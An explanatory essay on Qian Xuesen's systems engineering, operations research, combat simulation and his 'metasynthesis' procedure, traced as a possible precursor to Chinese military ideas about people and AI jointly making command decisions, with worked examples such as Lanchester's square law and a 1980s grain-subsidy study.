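# Qian Xuesen's metasynthesis and Chinese military thinking about humans and computers in command

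## Who was Qian Xuesen, and what did systems engineering mean in China?

Qian Xuesen (1911–2009; spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in older English texts) was an aerospace engineer who led China's early missile programme and later became the country's best-known advocate of systems engineering. Qian used "systems engineering" (系统工程) to mean the technique of organising and managing the planning, design, building and use of a whole system, such as a rocket, a factory or a national economy. Late in life he proposed a procedure for the hardest cases, called metasynthesis (综合集成), in which experts work through a problem with computer models over repeated rounds and people stay in charge.

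Chinese military writers now discuss "hybrid decision-making" (人机混合决策), meaning command decisions that people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce jointly. Qian's procedure is an obvious possible precursor of that idea, although he trained in the study of airflow and rockets and built his reputation on hardware. His working methods could bear on command because he came to regard building missiles as a model for managing almost anything.

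The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. The PLA's highest research institute, the Academy of Military Sciences, was founded in March 1958 and studies strategy, foreign militaries and the future of warfare for the military leadership. The PLA National Defense University, established in Beijing in 1985 on Deng Xiaoping's order, educates senior officers.

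### From Pasadena to the missile programme

Qian left China for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1935 and moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) a year later. He worked there under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and earned his doctorate in 1939. According to Caltech Library's *Death of JPL co founder*, he worked with von Kármán and Frank Malina to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for the US Army. In 1945 he went to Germany as a colonel to question German rocket scientists, including Wernher von Braun.

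In June 1950 the Army revoked Qian's security clearance over alleged communist associations. He packed eight crates and prepared to sail for Shanghai. Federal agents seized the crates and arrested him, though a later search of the papers found nothing classified. The government then started deportation proceedings but kept him from leaving, on the ground that he knew too much of military value, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Qian Xuesen dies at 98; rocket scientist helped establish Jet Propulsion Laboratory*. He lived under surveillance and partial house arrest until 1955, when the United States let him go in an apparent exchange for 11 captured American airmen.

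In 1956 Qian became the first director of the Fifth Academy of the Ministry of National Defense, the new body responsible for ballistic missiles. The Dongfeng missiles and, later, the Long March space rockets grew out of the programme he led.

Qian's fame in China should be used cautiously as evidence of his influence. In 1989 state bodies launched a public campaign to "learn from Qian Xuesen", and official biographies followed. The historian Ning Wang examined these books in 2011 and found that they cite no source material and portray him as nearly miraculous. Chinese authors, military or civilian, therefore have reasons to cite Qian that have little to do with learning from him.

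### Feedback and *Engineering Cybernetics*

Cut off from classified work during his five years of confinement, Qian turned to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had named in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action and uses the measurement to choose the next one. The standard household example, which Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *automatic feedback control system synthesis* used in 1955, is a thermostat that controls a furnace. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with the owner's setting and switches the furnace on or off according to the difference. This changes the room's temperature, which the thermostat then measures again.

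A little arithmetic shows why this needs a theory. Suppose a heating and cooling unit checks the room once an hour and makes a correction equal to some multiple *k* of the gap between the actual and the desired temperature. After each hour the remaining gap is (1 − *k*) times the old one. Start with a room 4 degrees too cold:

- With *k* = 0.5, the gap shrinks to 2 degrees, then 1, then a half.
- With *k* = 1.5, the room overshoots and is 2 degrees too warm, then 1 degree too cold, and settles down after a few swings.
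- With *k* = 2.5, the room goes from 4 degrees too cold to 6 too warm to 9 too cold, and each correction makes matters worse.

Engineers call the first two cases stable and the last unstable. In this example the system is stable when *k* lies between 0 and 2. But stability alone is a weak requirement. With *k* = 0.01 the system is stable, yet the room is still more than 3 degrees too cold after a full day. A missile's powered flight lasts minutes, so a correction that takes too long is useless. Ezra Krendel, who reviewed Qian's book when it was new, noted its practical view that the usual test of stability was inadequate and that the designer had to take further criteria from the physics of the problem.

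Qian's book *Engineering Cybernetics* was published in New York in 1954. The MIT Press Reader's *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics* notes that he wrote it under partial house arrest and built on Wiener's earlier *Cybernetics*. Wiener's work covered animals, machines and society but gave little engineering detail. According to Gao (2014), Qian filled in Wiener's outline and produced an engineering science of how parts relate and how they behave in combination.

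Two of its topics point towards his later work. One is the control of systems with many variables. In an engine, opening the fuel valve changes both the speed and the temperature, so separate controllers for speed and temperature will disturb each other. Qian explained how to design the controls jointly so that a command for one quantity leaves the others unchanged, which can't be achieved by designing each controller separately.

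The other topic is John von Neumann's theory of error control, which concerns how to build a reliable whole from unreliable parts. The simplest method is to use three copies of a component and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each copy fails one time in ten, the majority is wrong about 28 times in a thousand, provided that the device counting the votes works. The improvement comes entirely from the arrangement, since the parts are no better than before. This was a useful idea for Qian, who was about to build missiles in a country with little advanced industry.

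### Operations research

Qian also brought home operations research (运筹学), the use of mathematics to compare courses of action, usually to find the one that uses the fewest resources or achieves the most. Suppose two depots hold ten truckloads each, and two bases need ten each. A truck from the first depot takes 3 hours to reach the northern base and 5 to reach the southern one. From the second depot, the times are 4 hours and 9. Sending the first depot's trucks south and the second's north takes 90 truck-hours in total. The instinctive plan, which uses the fastest road first, sends the first depot's trucks north and leaves the second depot to supply the south, for a total of 120. Anyone can compare these two plans by hand, but planning for fifty depots requires an algorithm.

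He had encountered the military side of this subject in the United States, and The MIT Press Reader connects that experience with his early thoughts after the war about extending cybernetics to the social sciences. If that is right, his ambition to manage more than machines came before his return to China and the missile programme, and was not just a lesson from the programme's success.

In 1956 Qian and the mathematician Xu Guozhi started China's first operations research group, at the Institute of Mechanics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Operations Research Society of China's *About the ORSC* dates modern operations research in the country from that group. A second group had formed at the Institute of Mathematics by 1959, and the two merged there in 1960. Their topics included queues, transport, networks, quality control and economic analysis, nearly all as useful to a railway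 or a ministry as to an army. From 1963 the merged department taught China's first systematic university courses in operations research, at the University of Science and Technology of China. The PLA began using these methods in the same years, and Qian also contributed to that work, which became military operations research and military systems engineering.

### The overall design department

This kind of mathematics helps once someone has defined the options and what counts as a good result, which is much of the difficulty in a missile programme. Separate institutes build the engine, airframe, guidance equipment and launch gear, and a part that is excellent by itself can make the whole missile worse. Heavier guidance instruments, for example, may be more accurate, but their weight reduces the missile's range. A long, thin missile also bends in flight. If the instruments sense the bending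 and the control system responds as if the missile had changed course, its corrections can make the vibration worse, just as oversized corrections made the room swing between hotter and colder. This can happen even when the airframe and control teams have each done their work correctly by their own standards.

The Chinese programme gave this problem to a standing body, the overall design department (总体设计部). Engineers who knew the various specialities worked there under people with broader knowledge. The department usually designed no components itself. The military user set a general requirement for payload, range and accuracy. The department worked out an overall scheme that could meet this requirement and derived from it the technical requirements for each subsystem, such as a maximum weight or a minimum thrust. The institutes then designed the subsystems to meet those requirements.

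When two subsystems conflicted, or one could not meet its specifications, the department chose the solution that suited the missile as a whole, even if it made one team's job harder. The subsystem's designers then carried out the solution, unless the overall scheme had to change, in which case the department did it. The missile was also part of a larger system that included launch sites, crews, transport and communications, and the department had to take requirements from that system as well.

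This arrangement depended on authority. The programme had used separate technical and administrative lines of command since its engineers copied the Soviet R-2 missile. After a launch failure in 1962, which Qian investigated, the Fifth Academy formalised the system under Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's strategic weapons. A chief designer headed the technical line, while administrators were responsible for staff, money and schedules. The design department could settle disputes between the engine and guidance teams because both teams reported to the same chief designer and because the state wanted the missile badly enough to supply what the design required.

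### The 1978 article

Qian made the general case for systems engineering in "The technology of organisation and management: systems engineering" (组织管理的技术——系统工程), an article published in the Shanghai daily *Wenhui Bao* on 27 September 1978. He wrote it with Xu Guozhi and Wang Shouyun, a defence scientist who served as Qian's secretary. The Cultural Revolution had ended two years earlier, and China's leaders were looking for ways to run a damaged economy.

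Qian, Xu and Wang start from the scale of modern projects. One master craftsman can hold the whole of a small job in mind, but no single chief engineer can do so for a project with many thousands of participants. Such a project has to turn a vague initial requirement into definite work for each of those people, and then combine the results into something that functions, at a reasonable cost and in a reasonable time. The overall design department was an answer to both problems. The rest of their argument depends on their definition of a system as a whole with a particular function, made up of parts that interact and depend on one another. This definition fits an enterprise, a government department or an army as well as a rocket. They conclude that the design department had been practising a scientific method for systems in general, and that China should teach it as a profession. In further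 papers over the following year, Qian and his co-authors argued that the method applied to everything from factories to states.

The argument is sound on the division of labour, because any large undertaking has parts that interact and somebody has to answer for the whole. It is weaker on why the design department succeeded. A missile has one customer, a clear purpose and a test flight that shows whether the design works, and its parts obey known physics. Factory workers and farmers, however, respond to the plans made for them and may disagree about what those plans are for. In war, the system includes an enemy who is trying to defeat the design. Qian's own record also shows how badly an engineer's calculations can fail outside engineering. In 1958 he had published an article that lent scientific support to the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive for rapid growth in farm and factory output,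 which ended in famine.

Qian also wanted systems engineering to have a respectable place among the sciences, so he divided them into three levels. Engineering technique changes the world directly, as in designing a particular aircraft. Technical science supplies the theory that many techniques share, as aerodynamics does for aircraft and missiles. Basic science, such as physics, studies the underlying laws. The scheme reflects his own career, since he had spent his Caltech years on the middle level, turning fluid mechanics into rules that designers could use.

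In this ordering, systems engineering belongs to the level of technique, and military systems engineering is one of its several branches. Operations research and control theory, including the subject matter of *Engineering Cybernetics*, belong to technical science. Qian called the basic science of systems 系统学 (roughly, "systematology"), but it had very little content yet. No one had a general theory of how large systems made of many different parts behave, especially when some of the parts are people. He spent much of the 1980s trying to develop one, and metasynthesis came out of that work.

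## How did the Chinese military take up systems engineering and operations research?

Operations research reached the Chinese military first, through the missile programme, and systems engineering followed about twenty years later. According to the CIA's *Qian Xuesen* (1992), an English abstract of an article in Beijing's *Science and Technology Daily*, Qian founded China's first military operations research body, the Combat Research Office, inside the Fifth Academy. The office studied the development and assessment of weapons. The newspaper ran the article in November 1991, weeks after the state gave Qian a high scientific honour, so it may give him too much credit.

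A missile academy had work for such an office. Suppose one missile has a 30 per cent chance of destroying its target. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* missiles succeeds is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, so it takes seven missiles to pass 90 per cent. Better guidance that doubles each missile's chance to 60 per cent cuts the number to three. Planners can then ask whether the better guidance costs less than four extra missiles with their launchers and crews.

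### Foreign methods and Chinese uses

Nearly all of the mathematics came from abroad. Hu (2023), in *中国运筹学初创记* (roughly, "How operations research began in China"), traces the field to Britain, where the physicist Patrick Blackett assembled an eleven-member group in August 1940 to study radar, anti-aircraft guns and convoys. The group included mathematicians, biologists, an astronomer and an army officer. In the United States, George Dantzig developed linear programming while planning the Air Force's use of men, aircraft and money. The method finds the best allocation of limited resources when costs and limits grow in proportion to the amounts used, as in the problem of the two depots and two bases.

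Qian and Xu Guozhi discussed the new subject on the ship that brought them home in 1955. They thought it would suit a socialist economy because its aim was the best result for the whole. They also expected capitalist countries to neglect this use because those countries did not plan their economies. Soviet advisers in China objected that applying mathematics to the national economy was revisionism, the communist term for betraying Marxist doctrine. Yet the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had set out the main idea of linear programming in 1939, and Qian's institute published a Chinese translation of his book in 1959. In 1960 another Soviet specialist, Nikolai Vorobiev, came to Beijing to lecture on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on an opponent's choices.

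The Chinese additions were mostly in how people organised and applied these methods. Xu staffed the first research group equally from natural science, engineering and social science. The group visited railways, cotton mills and reservoirs to find problems to work on. By 1965 the navy had sent its third class of trainees to the operations research department at the Institute of Mathematics.

The Cultural Revolution halted much of this work the following year. Contact with American specialists resumed at the end of the 1970s. *The Chinese-U.S. Symposium on Systems Analysis* lists Dantzig among the early visitors and mentions a trip by another American, Leon Lasdon, in December 1978, just before the two countries established diplomatic relations. These were civilian exchanges, but armies can use the same methods, such as algorithms for allocating trucks.

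### The 1979 lecture

From the spring of 1978 Qian lectured on operations research and systems engineering in Beijing, Chengdu, Kunming and Changsha, and the *Wenhui Bao* article of that September grew out of these talks. In July 1979 he lectured on military systems engineering (军事系统工程) to senior officers of the PLA's general headquarters.

A method meant to test plans without moving troops or burning fuel had an obvious appeal in 1979. The PLA had suffered heavy losses in a short war against Vietnam that February and March, and Deng Xiaoping was putting economic growth ahead of military spending. War on the Rocks' *The People’s Liberation Army on Wargaming* describes how Deng's government slashed the military budget, shifted the emphasis in military education from training whole units to training individuals, and began to ask the academies for analysis as well as graduates.

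Qian proposed that the PLA develop military systems engineering as a professional speciality, with operations research as its theory. It would cover force design, weapons selection, planning and command. He was applying to war an argument he had drawn from missile work, that specialists should study the whole before anyone decides on the parts.

Qian's most influential point was that combat simulation makes experiments possible by providing a "combat laboratory" (作战实验室). A general can't refight a real battle with the reserves sent in two hours earlier, the way a chemist can rerun a reaction and change only the temperature. In a simulation, officers could try out a plan, find its faults, predict its effects, compare weapons and come up with new ideas about how to fight. Qian called such experiments an epoch-making change in the methods of military science.

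An experiment of this kind gives analysts controlled conditions that no real battle offers. They might start by specifying the forces on each side, the ground, the rates of movement and fire, and the rules by which each side acts. Random numbers determine chance events, such as whether a shot hits. The computer then simulates the battle 100 times with the reserve committed after two hours and 100 times with it committed after four. Suppose the defenders hold their position in 62 of the early runs and 48 of the late ones. That gap of 14 is only about twice what chance alone would typically produce, so the analysts would want many more runs before advising anyone.

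The comparison with a laboratory is misleading in one respect, because a simulation only works out the consequences of its builders' assumptions. A laboratory experiment can refute a chemist's theory, since the chemicals react the same way whatever the chemist believes. If the builders of a simulation overrate the defenders' guns, every run will repeat the mistake. The missile programme could expose such errors with test flights, but an army at peace has only exercises and old records, which are poor substitutes.

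American officials were raising a similar problem while Qian was recommending the method. *Models, Data, And War*, a 1980 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, criticised the foundations of quantitative defence analysis, on which the Pentagon was spending about $250 million a year. *The Base of Sand Problem*, a 1991 paper by Davis and Blumenthal for the American research organisation RAND, gave the problem the name now usually used for it. The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies historical combat, attributes the problem to how little anyone knows from data about real combat. China had even less of this data in computer-ready form, and its analysts were starting later.

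### The institutions

In 1979 Qian, Xu Guozhi, the missile-control specialist Song Jian, the mathematician Guan Zhaozhi and others proposed a national society for systems engineering. The IFSR, an international federation of systems research societies, dates the formal founding of the Systems Engineering Society of China to 18 November 1980, in Beijing. Its purpose was academic exchange. Qian and the economist Xue Muqiao became joint honorary chairmen, and the choice of an economist reflects the founders' intention to go far beyond engineering. The society now lists 27 committees, with military systems engineering first and others for agriculture, education, forestry and grassland. Military analysts thus belonged to a mostly civilian profession and could take methods from it.

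With Qian's encouragement, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which received that name in 1978, set up a department of systems engineering and mathematics at the end of the 1970s to train people to model weapons and forces as whole systems. The university still works in this field. *智能决策在军事体系工程的研究综述* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2025), a NUDT-led review of intelligent decision-making in military systems engineering, treats operations research as one approach to the subject, alongside machine learning.

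The Academy of Military Sciences brought operations research into its own work and had an institute of military operations research by 1987. That year the institute edited a book on the international situation and defence strategy, which included an essay on China's strategic problems over the next fifteen years. Soviet policy cannot be forecast with equations in the way that missiles can be counted, so despite the institute's name, its researchers must have relied heavily on the judgement of area specialists.

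These bodies grew unevenly. The PLA cut about a million men in the 1980s, and War on the Rocks describes its professional education as patchy for much of Deng's first decade. The existence of a department or committee is evidence that the PLA wanted analysts, but much weaker evidence that field commanders used their work.

### What the analysts computed

*运筹学学科综述* (2015), a survey of the discipline by the Operations Research Society of China, describes operations research as a sequence of steps. Researchers build a mathematical model of the problem, study what a solution would look like, design an algorithm, run it on a computer, and then judge whether the model was valid before proposing any action. The classic model of combat is a pair of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War.

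Lanchester considered two forces, each of which can fire at any unit on the other side. The rate at which a force loses units then depends on how many enemies are shooting at it. If *B* and *R* are the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting, and *k* is the number of enemy units that one unit destroys per hour, then

d*B*/d*t* = −*kR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*kB*.

Multiplying the first equation by 2*B* and the second by 2*R* gives the same right-hand side, −2*kBR*, in both cases. So *B*² and *R*² fall at the same rate, and the difference between them never changes:

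*B*² − *R*² = constant.

This is Lanchester's square law. Suppose 1,000 Blue units fight 800 equally effective Red units until Red has none left. The constant is 1,000² − 800² = 360,000, which is 600², so about 600 Blue units survive. Blue loses 400 units and destroys 800, although it started with an advantage of only five to four.

The reason is that the advantage compounds. If *k* is one tenth and each step is an hour, Blue destroys 100 units and loses 80 in the first hour, which leaves 920 against 700. After the second hour, it is 850 against 608. Blue's advantage has grown from 1.25:1 to about 1.4:1, and it keeps growing.

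Under the square law, a larger force can lose by dividing itself. If Blue sends its 1,000 units into battle in two separate groups of 500, Red's 800 can beat the first group with about 624 units left, then beat the second with about 374 left. Mao had long taught his commanders to concentrate superior numbers against one part of the enemy at a time, and the square law gives a mathematical reason for doing so. When the forces differ in effectiveness, the strength of each is its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers. Red's 800 would therefore need to be about 56 per cent more effective per unit to match Blue's 1,000, and a force half the size of its enemy would need to be four times as effective. China had many soldiers and old equipment, so it had good reason to study this trade-off between numbers and quality.

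But the equation leaves out a great deal:

- **Deception.** A decoy may draw fire, or a feint may hold half of Blue's units in the wrong place. The equation assumes that every unit is present, sees the enemy and shoots at real targets.
- **Morale.** Forces seldom fight to the last unit. If Red breaks after losing 30 per cent of its strength, Blue has about 821 units left, not 600.
- **Terrain.** In a mountain pass only the leading units can fire, and superior numbers count for much less.
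- **A change of plan.** Either side may withdraw, bring up reserves or attack somewhere else, while in the equation both keep shooting until the end.

Lanchester's equations also leave out supply, fatigue and the quality of leadership. An analyst can add terms for some of these, but someone has to give each new term a value. The Dupuy Institute places Lanchester's theory in a tradition that compares weapons with weapons, in contrast to the assessments of tactics, skill, morale and leadership that military staffs and historians routinely make.

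Game theory deals with part of what Lanchester omitted, since it allows the enemy to choose. Hu recounts a standard example from early 1943, when a Japanese convoy had to sail from Rabaul to Lae in New Guinea by a route either north or south of the island of New Britain. The American air commander, George Kenney, had to decide where to concentrate the search. In the usual textbook version, the days of bombing that Kenney could expect were these:

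| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| **Search north** | 2 | 2 |
| **Search south** | 1 | 3 |

Searching north guarantees Kenney two days, while searching south might yield only one. The Japanese face at most two days on the northern route and as many as three on the southern. Each side protects itself against its worst case by choosing north, and both did. Analysts drew up the table later, and neither commander needed it to make that choice. The table shows why the choice was reasonable and why neither side would have gained if it alone had chosen differently.

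In 1960 the mathematician Wu Wenjun gave the subject a Chinese precedent by pointing out that an old story about the general Tian Ji was a problem in game theory. Tian Ji raced three horses against three of the king of Qi's. The king's best horse was a little faster than Tian Ji's best, and the same was true of their middling and worst horses. On the advice of the strategist Sun Bin, Tian Ji ran his worst horse against the king's best, his best against the king's middling one, and his middling one against the king's worst, so he lost one race and won two.

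Tian Ji can run his horses in six orders, and only one of them beats any given order of the king's. He wins every time if he knows the king's order, but only one time in six if both choose in secret and at random. The whole gain from Sun Bin's trick therefore comes from information about the opponent, which deception in war is meant to deny.

Later work included the chain of command in its models. *兵力部署优化问题的两层规划模型*, a 1997 paper on the optimal deployment of forces, uses a model with two levels of command. In a model of this type, the senior commander divides units among subordinates and has to foresee how they will use them to do their own tasks as well as they can. The overall design department faced a similar problem with its subsystem teams.

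### Art or calculation?

Many soldiers doubted that mathematics could deal with the important part of command. This doubt has a long history in China. Yue Fei, a twelfth-century general, famously remarked that the subtle use of formations depends on the commander's mind. Communist doctrine also supported the doubt. Mao wrote in 1938 that weapons are important in war but that people decide the outcome, and he condemned the opposite view as mechanical. A model that reduces two armies to numbers and rates of fire is open to the same charge.

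Good military arguments support this side. No two battles are alike, so an average from past battles may be a poor guide to the next. Surprise often comes from doing what looks inefficient, and an enemy who has the same model can predict a commander who always follows its output. The qualities that hold a unit together under fire are also the hardest to measure.

The other side could also appeal to tradition. *The Art of War*, attributed to Sunzi, opens with the claim that the side that calculates more before a battle will win. Qian had first called operations research 运用学, roughly "the study of use", but disliked the term. Zhou Huazhang, an economist who had trained in Chicago, suggested the present name, 运筹学. The character 筹 refers to the counting rods of ancient China, and the name recalls a passage by the ancient historian Sima Qian. In it, the first Han emperor admits that his adviser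 Zhang Liang was better than he was at sitting in a tent and planning victories a thousand *li* away. The emperor goes on to praise one man for keeping the army supplied and another for leading it in battle, and he credits his success to his ability to use all three men.

The systems engineers also divided the labour between commander and computer. In Qian's account of the combat laboratory, officers bring plans to the computer, which helps them find faults, estimate effects and think of alternatives. None of the uses he listed has the computer choose the plan. On this view, the computer handles quantitative questions, such as whether the ammunition can arrive before the attack begins. The commander still has to decide what to attempt, what the enemy is likely to believe and how much risk to accept.

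Experience in civilian work gave this answer some support. During the Great Leap Forward, operations researchers found that grain-transport staff already had their own method for planning rail shipments. The staff drew the flows on a map and removed detours and cases where grain travelled in opposite directions on the same line. Mathematicians then proved, in about a week, that the method gave the best plan. At a Beijing mill, by contrast, practical experience contradicted a calculation. In 1958 the quality-control specialist Liu Yuanzhang measured a few samples of cotton there and used a textbook formula to calculate the range of fibre sizes. The older engineers laughed because they had never seen cotton as uneven as the result implied.

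At the mill, experienced people could check the answer against the cotton they handled every day. After a long peace, few officers can check a simulated battle against their own experience, and a precise figure may impress them more than it should. Analysts may also determine which options look sensible by choosing what to model, even if the commander keeps the right to decide. Dividing the labour therefore protects the commander's judgement only if the commander understands the assumptions and can challenge them.

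The 1979 lecture made a strong case for using models, but it had no worked-out procedure for including knowledge that people can't put into numbers, such as a veteran's sense that a unit is close to breaking.

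## What is metasynthesis, and why did Qian think models alone were not enough?

Qian published such a procedure in January 1990, in the Shanghai journal *Ziran Zazhi* (自然杂志, roughly "Nature Magazine"). His co-authors were Yu Jingyuan, a systems engineer at a research institute of the aerospace ministry, and Dai Ruwei, who worked on pattern recognition at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. An English version followed in 1993. In metasynthesis, as they describe it, experts' opinions are turned into a computer model, and the experts ask for corrections until they believe its results. Qian later proposed a special workplace for this, called the seminar hall.

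The three authors meant the procedure for one class of systems, which they called open complex giant systems (开放的复杂巨系统). They based their case for it on what makes these systems unusual.

### A rocket, a gas, an economy and an army

Qian, Yu and Dai sort systems by how many parts they have, how many kinds of part, and how complicated the relations between them are. A measuring instrument is a small system, and a factory with dozens or hundreds of parts is a large one. They class both as simple because an analyst can work out the behaviour of the whole by combining the effects of its parts on one another, using a large computer if necessary.

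A giant system has thousands, millions or billions of parts. It is simple if the parts are of few kinds and affect one another in simple ways, as in a laser. It is complex if they are of many kinds, form several levels and have complicated relations. A complex giant system is also open if it exchanges matter, energy or information with its surroundings. The paper's examples of open complex giant systems include the brain, the human body, the geographical environment, society and galaxies.

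For Qian's purposes a rocket is a simple system, even though it is hard to build and its many thousands of components, of many kinds, would make it complex by count alone. The overall design department wrote the specifications, and engineers could try out the parts on test stands, so the department could work out the whole from the parts. The classification depends less on the number of components than on whether anyone can do this.

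Physicists describe a gas with averages because they cannot track every molecule and do not need to. A cubic metre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules of a few kinds, which do little except collide. When the parts are independent, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of their number. With 100 parts, the error is a tenth of the variation in a single part. With a million it is a thousandth, and with 10²⁵ it is too small to measure.

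People do not act as independently as molecules, so averaging works less well on an economy, even one with more than a billion people, as China's had in 1990. In the summer of 1988, city residents who heard that prices would rise emptied the shops and withdrew their savings, and the rush pushed prices up. People's departures from the average all went in the same direction, so they did not cancel out despite the large population. Families, firms and ministries also make decisions at different levels, and each learns from what the others do.

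An army at war has all these features, and it also faces an enemy. War therefore belongs in Qian's class, even though an army has far fewer parts than a cup of air has molecules. Lanchester's square law treats two armies much as a physicist treats a gas. Most of what it leaves out depends on differences between units, the chain of command, and information that the enemy may have planted.

The class of open complex giant systems is too broad to be much help in choosing a method. It includes both galaxies and societies. Astrophysicists have had considerable success simulating galaxies from gravity and the physics of gas, but nobody can simulate a society in the same way. Knowing that a system belongs to the class is a reason to avoid certain shortcuts, but it gives little idea of what to do instead.

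### The argument in four steps

The reasoning of the 1990 article comes down to this:

1. Nobody can at present derive the behaviour of an open complex giant system from the behaviour of its parts.
2. Experts have useful knowledge of such systems, but each knows only a part, and much of it is not in numbers.
3. A modeller needs that knowledge to build a model, and can use the model to test it.
4. Experts and models therefore have to work in a single procedure.

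The authors aimed the first claim at colleagues who applied familiar methods without thinking. They wrote that game theory could be a good tool for studying society, but that its existing form oversimplified human psychology and social life. They similarly criticized system dynamics, the American engineer Jay Forrester's method of simulating stocks and flows linked by feedback, and noted that Forrester himself had urged caution about how far to believe the models.

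Weather forecasting is a difficult case for this claim, because the atmosphere is open, enormous and shaped by processes at many scales, yet forecasters calculate tomorrow's weather from physical laws and have been getting better at it for decades. Social scientists have also built agent-based models, which simulate thousands of individual buyers or households to see what overall pattern they produce. Qian could reply that a forecast doesn't change how air behaves, but shoppers who hear that prices will rise behave differently. An agent-based model also needs a rule for each kind of person, and the modeller has to get that rule from someone who knows such people.

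That reply is enough to defend the claim that no general theory of societies exists yet. The article goes further and calls metasynthesis the only method that can now deal with such systems effectively. As evidence, it cites studies of the economy, geography and the human body. The studies of the human body included qigong, a traditional breathing practice, and supposed paranormal abilities, which Qian had championed for about a decade. Nobody has shown that these abilities exist, so if the method seemed to its users to work well on them, that is a reason to trust it less.

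There is a large body of evidence against the claim about experts. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. Philip Tetlock later collected thousands of forecasts from political experts and found that the experts seldom beat crude rules such as "no change". A defender of Qian can answer that these studies tested how well experts weigh evidence to make a prediction. Metasynthesis uses experts mainly at an earlier stage, to identify what matters and how things are connected. Robyn Dawes, who extended Meehl's work, thought experts were good at choosing what to look at, as long as a formula was used to combine the information. But in Qian's procedure experts also judge the final result, and Meehl's evidence counts against that step.

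The third claim looks circular, since a model built on experts' assumptions has the same weakness as a combat simulation. But the model can still be used to find contradictions between experts. Suppose one expert expects farmers to earn as much as before, another expects townspeople to pay no more for grain, and a third expects the state's deficit to fall. Each forecast may sound sensible alone, but together they leave no one to cover the full cost of the grain.

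A model can also fail to match past statistics. But matching them was weak evidence that a model was good, because China had only about 35 years of national figures in the mid-1980s, some of them very poor. An analyst can usually make even a bad model fit 35 annual figures exactly if it has 35 adjustable parameters, and Qian, Yu and Dai had in mind models with tens, hundreds or even thousands.

Even someone who accepts the first three steps may doubt the fourth, because China's most successful reform of the period began with local trials. Villages in Anhui began to divide collective land among households in 1978, harvests rose, and the state gradually let the practice spread. A local trial tests a policy on real people and needs neither a panel nor a computer. But some decisions can't be tried on a small scale. If only one province raises the price of grain, traders will move grain across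 its borders and distort the result, and a country can't test a war by fighting a small one first. Qian's argument is strongest for decisions like these, and the article's main example was one of them.

### Grain prices, subsidies and wages

Li Bingkun (1993), in *继续深入进行价格改革的几点思考* (roughly, "Some thoughts on carrying price reform further"), records that in 1979 the State Council raised the prices it paid for 18 major farm products, including grain, cooking oil, cotton and pigs, by an average of 24.8 per cent. The state also paid 50 per cent more for grain that farmers delivered above their quota. It kept the price of rationed grain in the towns low, and the treasury covered the difference.

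Under this arrangement, the state's losses grew faster than farmers' deliveries. Suppose farmers owe a quota of 100 sacks at 10 yuan each and receive 15 yuan for every further sack, while the state resells everything at 10. If they deliver 120 sacks, the state loses 5 yuan on each of the last 20, or 100 yuan in total. If a good harvest raises deliveries by a third, to 160 sacks, the loss triples to 300 yuan. China had a run of good harvests in the early 1980s, and the subsidies became a main cause of the central government's deficit.

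In the mid-1980s, Yu's institute worked with economists to study whether the government could use retail prices and wages to reduce the subsidies. The 1990 article uses the study to explain how the procedure works.

The process begins with a meeting where economists, administrators and systems engineers discuss how the mechanism works, what is wrong with it and what might fix it. They form a hypothesis, in this case roughly that the state could raise retail prices and compensate people through their wages. They also decide what the system includes and sort its variables into four groups. Control variables are those the government can set, such as the retail price of grain. Environmental variables, such as the weather, come from outside the system. State variables describe the system's condition, such as household savings. Output variables are the results the leadership cares about, such as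 the deficit and the real income of townspeople.

A simple example shows why the hypothesis needed checking. If grain sells at 3 yuan a sack below cost and townspeople buy 100 sacks, the subsidy is 300 yuan. The state can raise the price by 3 yuan and add 300 yuan to wages, which leaves its budget unchanged. If sales later reach 120 sacks, the state saves 60 yuan, because the old subsidy would have cost 360 yuan and the compensation is still 300. But households may spend some of the extra wages on pork or cloth and drive up those prices, and state factories with a bigger wage bill will hand over less profit to the treasury. An experienced economist can name each of these effects, but can't tell from experience whether together they outweigh the saving.

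So the team built a model, basing the form of the equations on economic theory and taking most of the coefficients from statistics. People who knew the field filled gaps. The researchers then ran the model with different combinations of prices and wages to look for the best policy, the next best and those that were merely satisfactory. Officers were to try out plans in Qian's combat laboratory in much the same way.

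The same mix of experts then judged whether the results were credible. If not, the modellers changed the equations or the parameters and ran everything again. This could take many rounds, and it ended when experts from the various fields all found the results credible. The group wrote its conclusions and policy advice only after that. Qian, Yu and Dai held that the initial guess had by then become a conclusion with an adequate scientific basis.

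The rule cannot deliver that. Suppose the hypothesis is false, and a properly conducted run of the model has only a 20 per cent chance of seeming to support it. If the group reworks the model after every unwelcome result and stops at the first welcome one, the chance of a welcome result within five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. This can happen even when the experts are honest, because most people examine surprising results more closely than expected ones. The procedure in the 1990 article does not require the group to write down in advance which results would make it abandon the hypothesis, or to keep back some of the data for a final test, though either step would help protect against this problem.

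The government's next actions support the study only slightly. In 1985 it freed the prices of many non-staple foods. Prices of fruit, vegetables, eggs and poultry rose by more than 20 per cent over the year, and the state paid each urban resident a food subsidy of 7.5 yuan, about 8 per cent of an average salary. The researchers had been examining this kind of policy, a price rise with compensation. Grain prices were more sensitive, and according to the CIA's *China's Economy in 1985*, Premier Zhao Ziyang announced in January 1986 that there would be no major price reforms that year. The state did not raise the urban price of rationed grain until 1991, the first increase in about 25 years, and raised it again in 1992.

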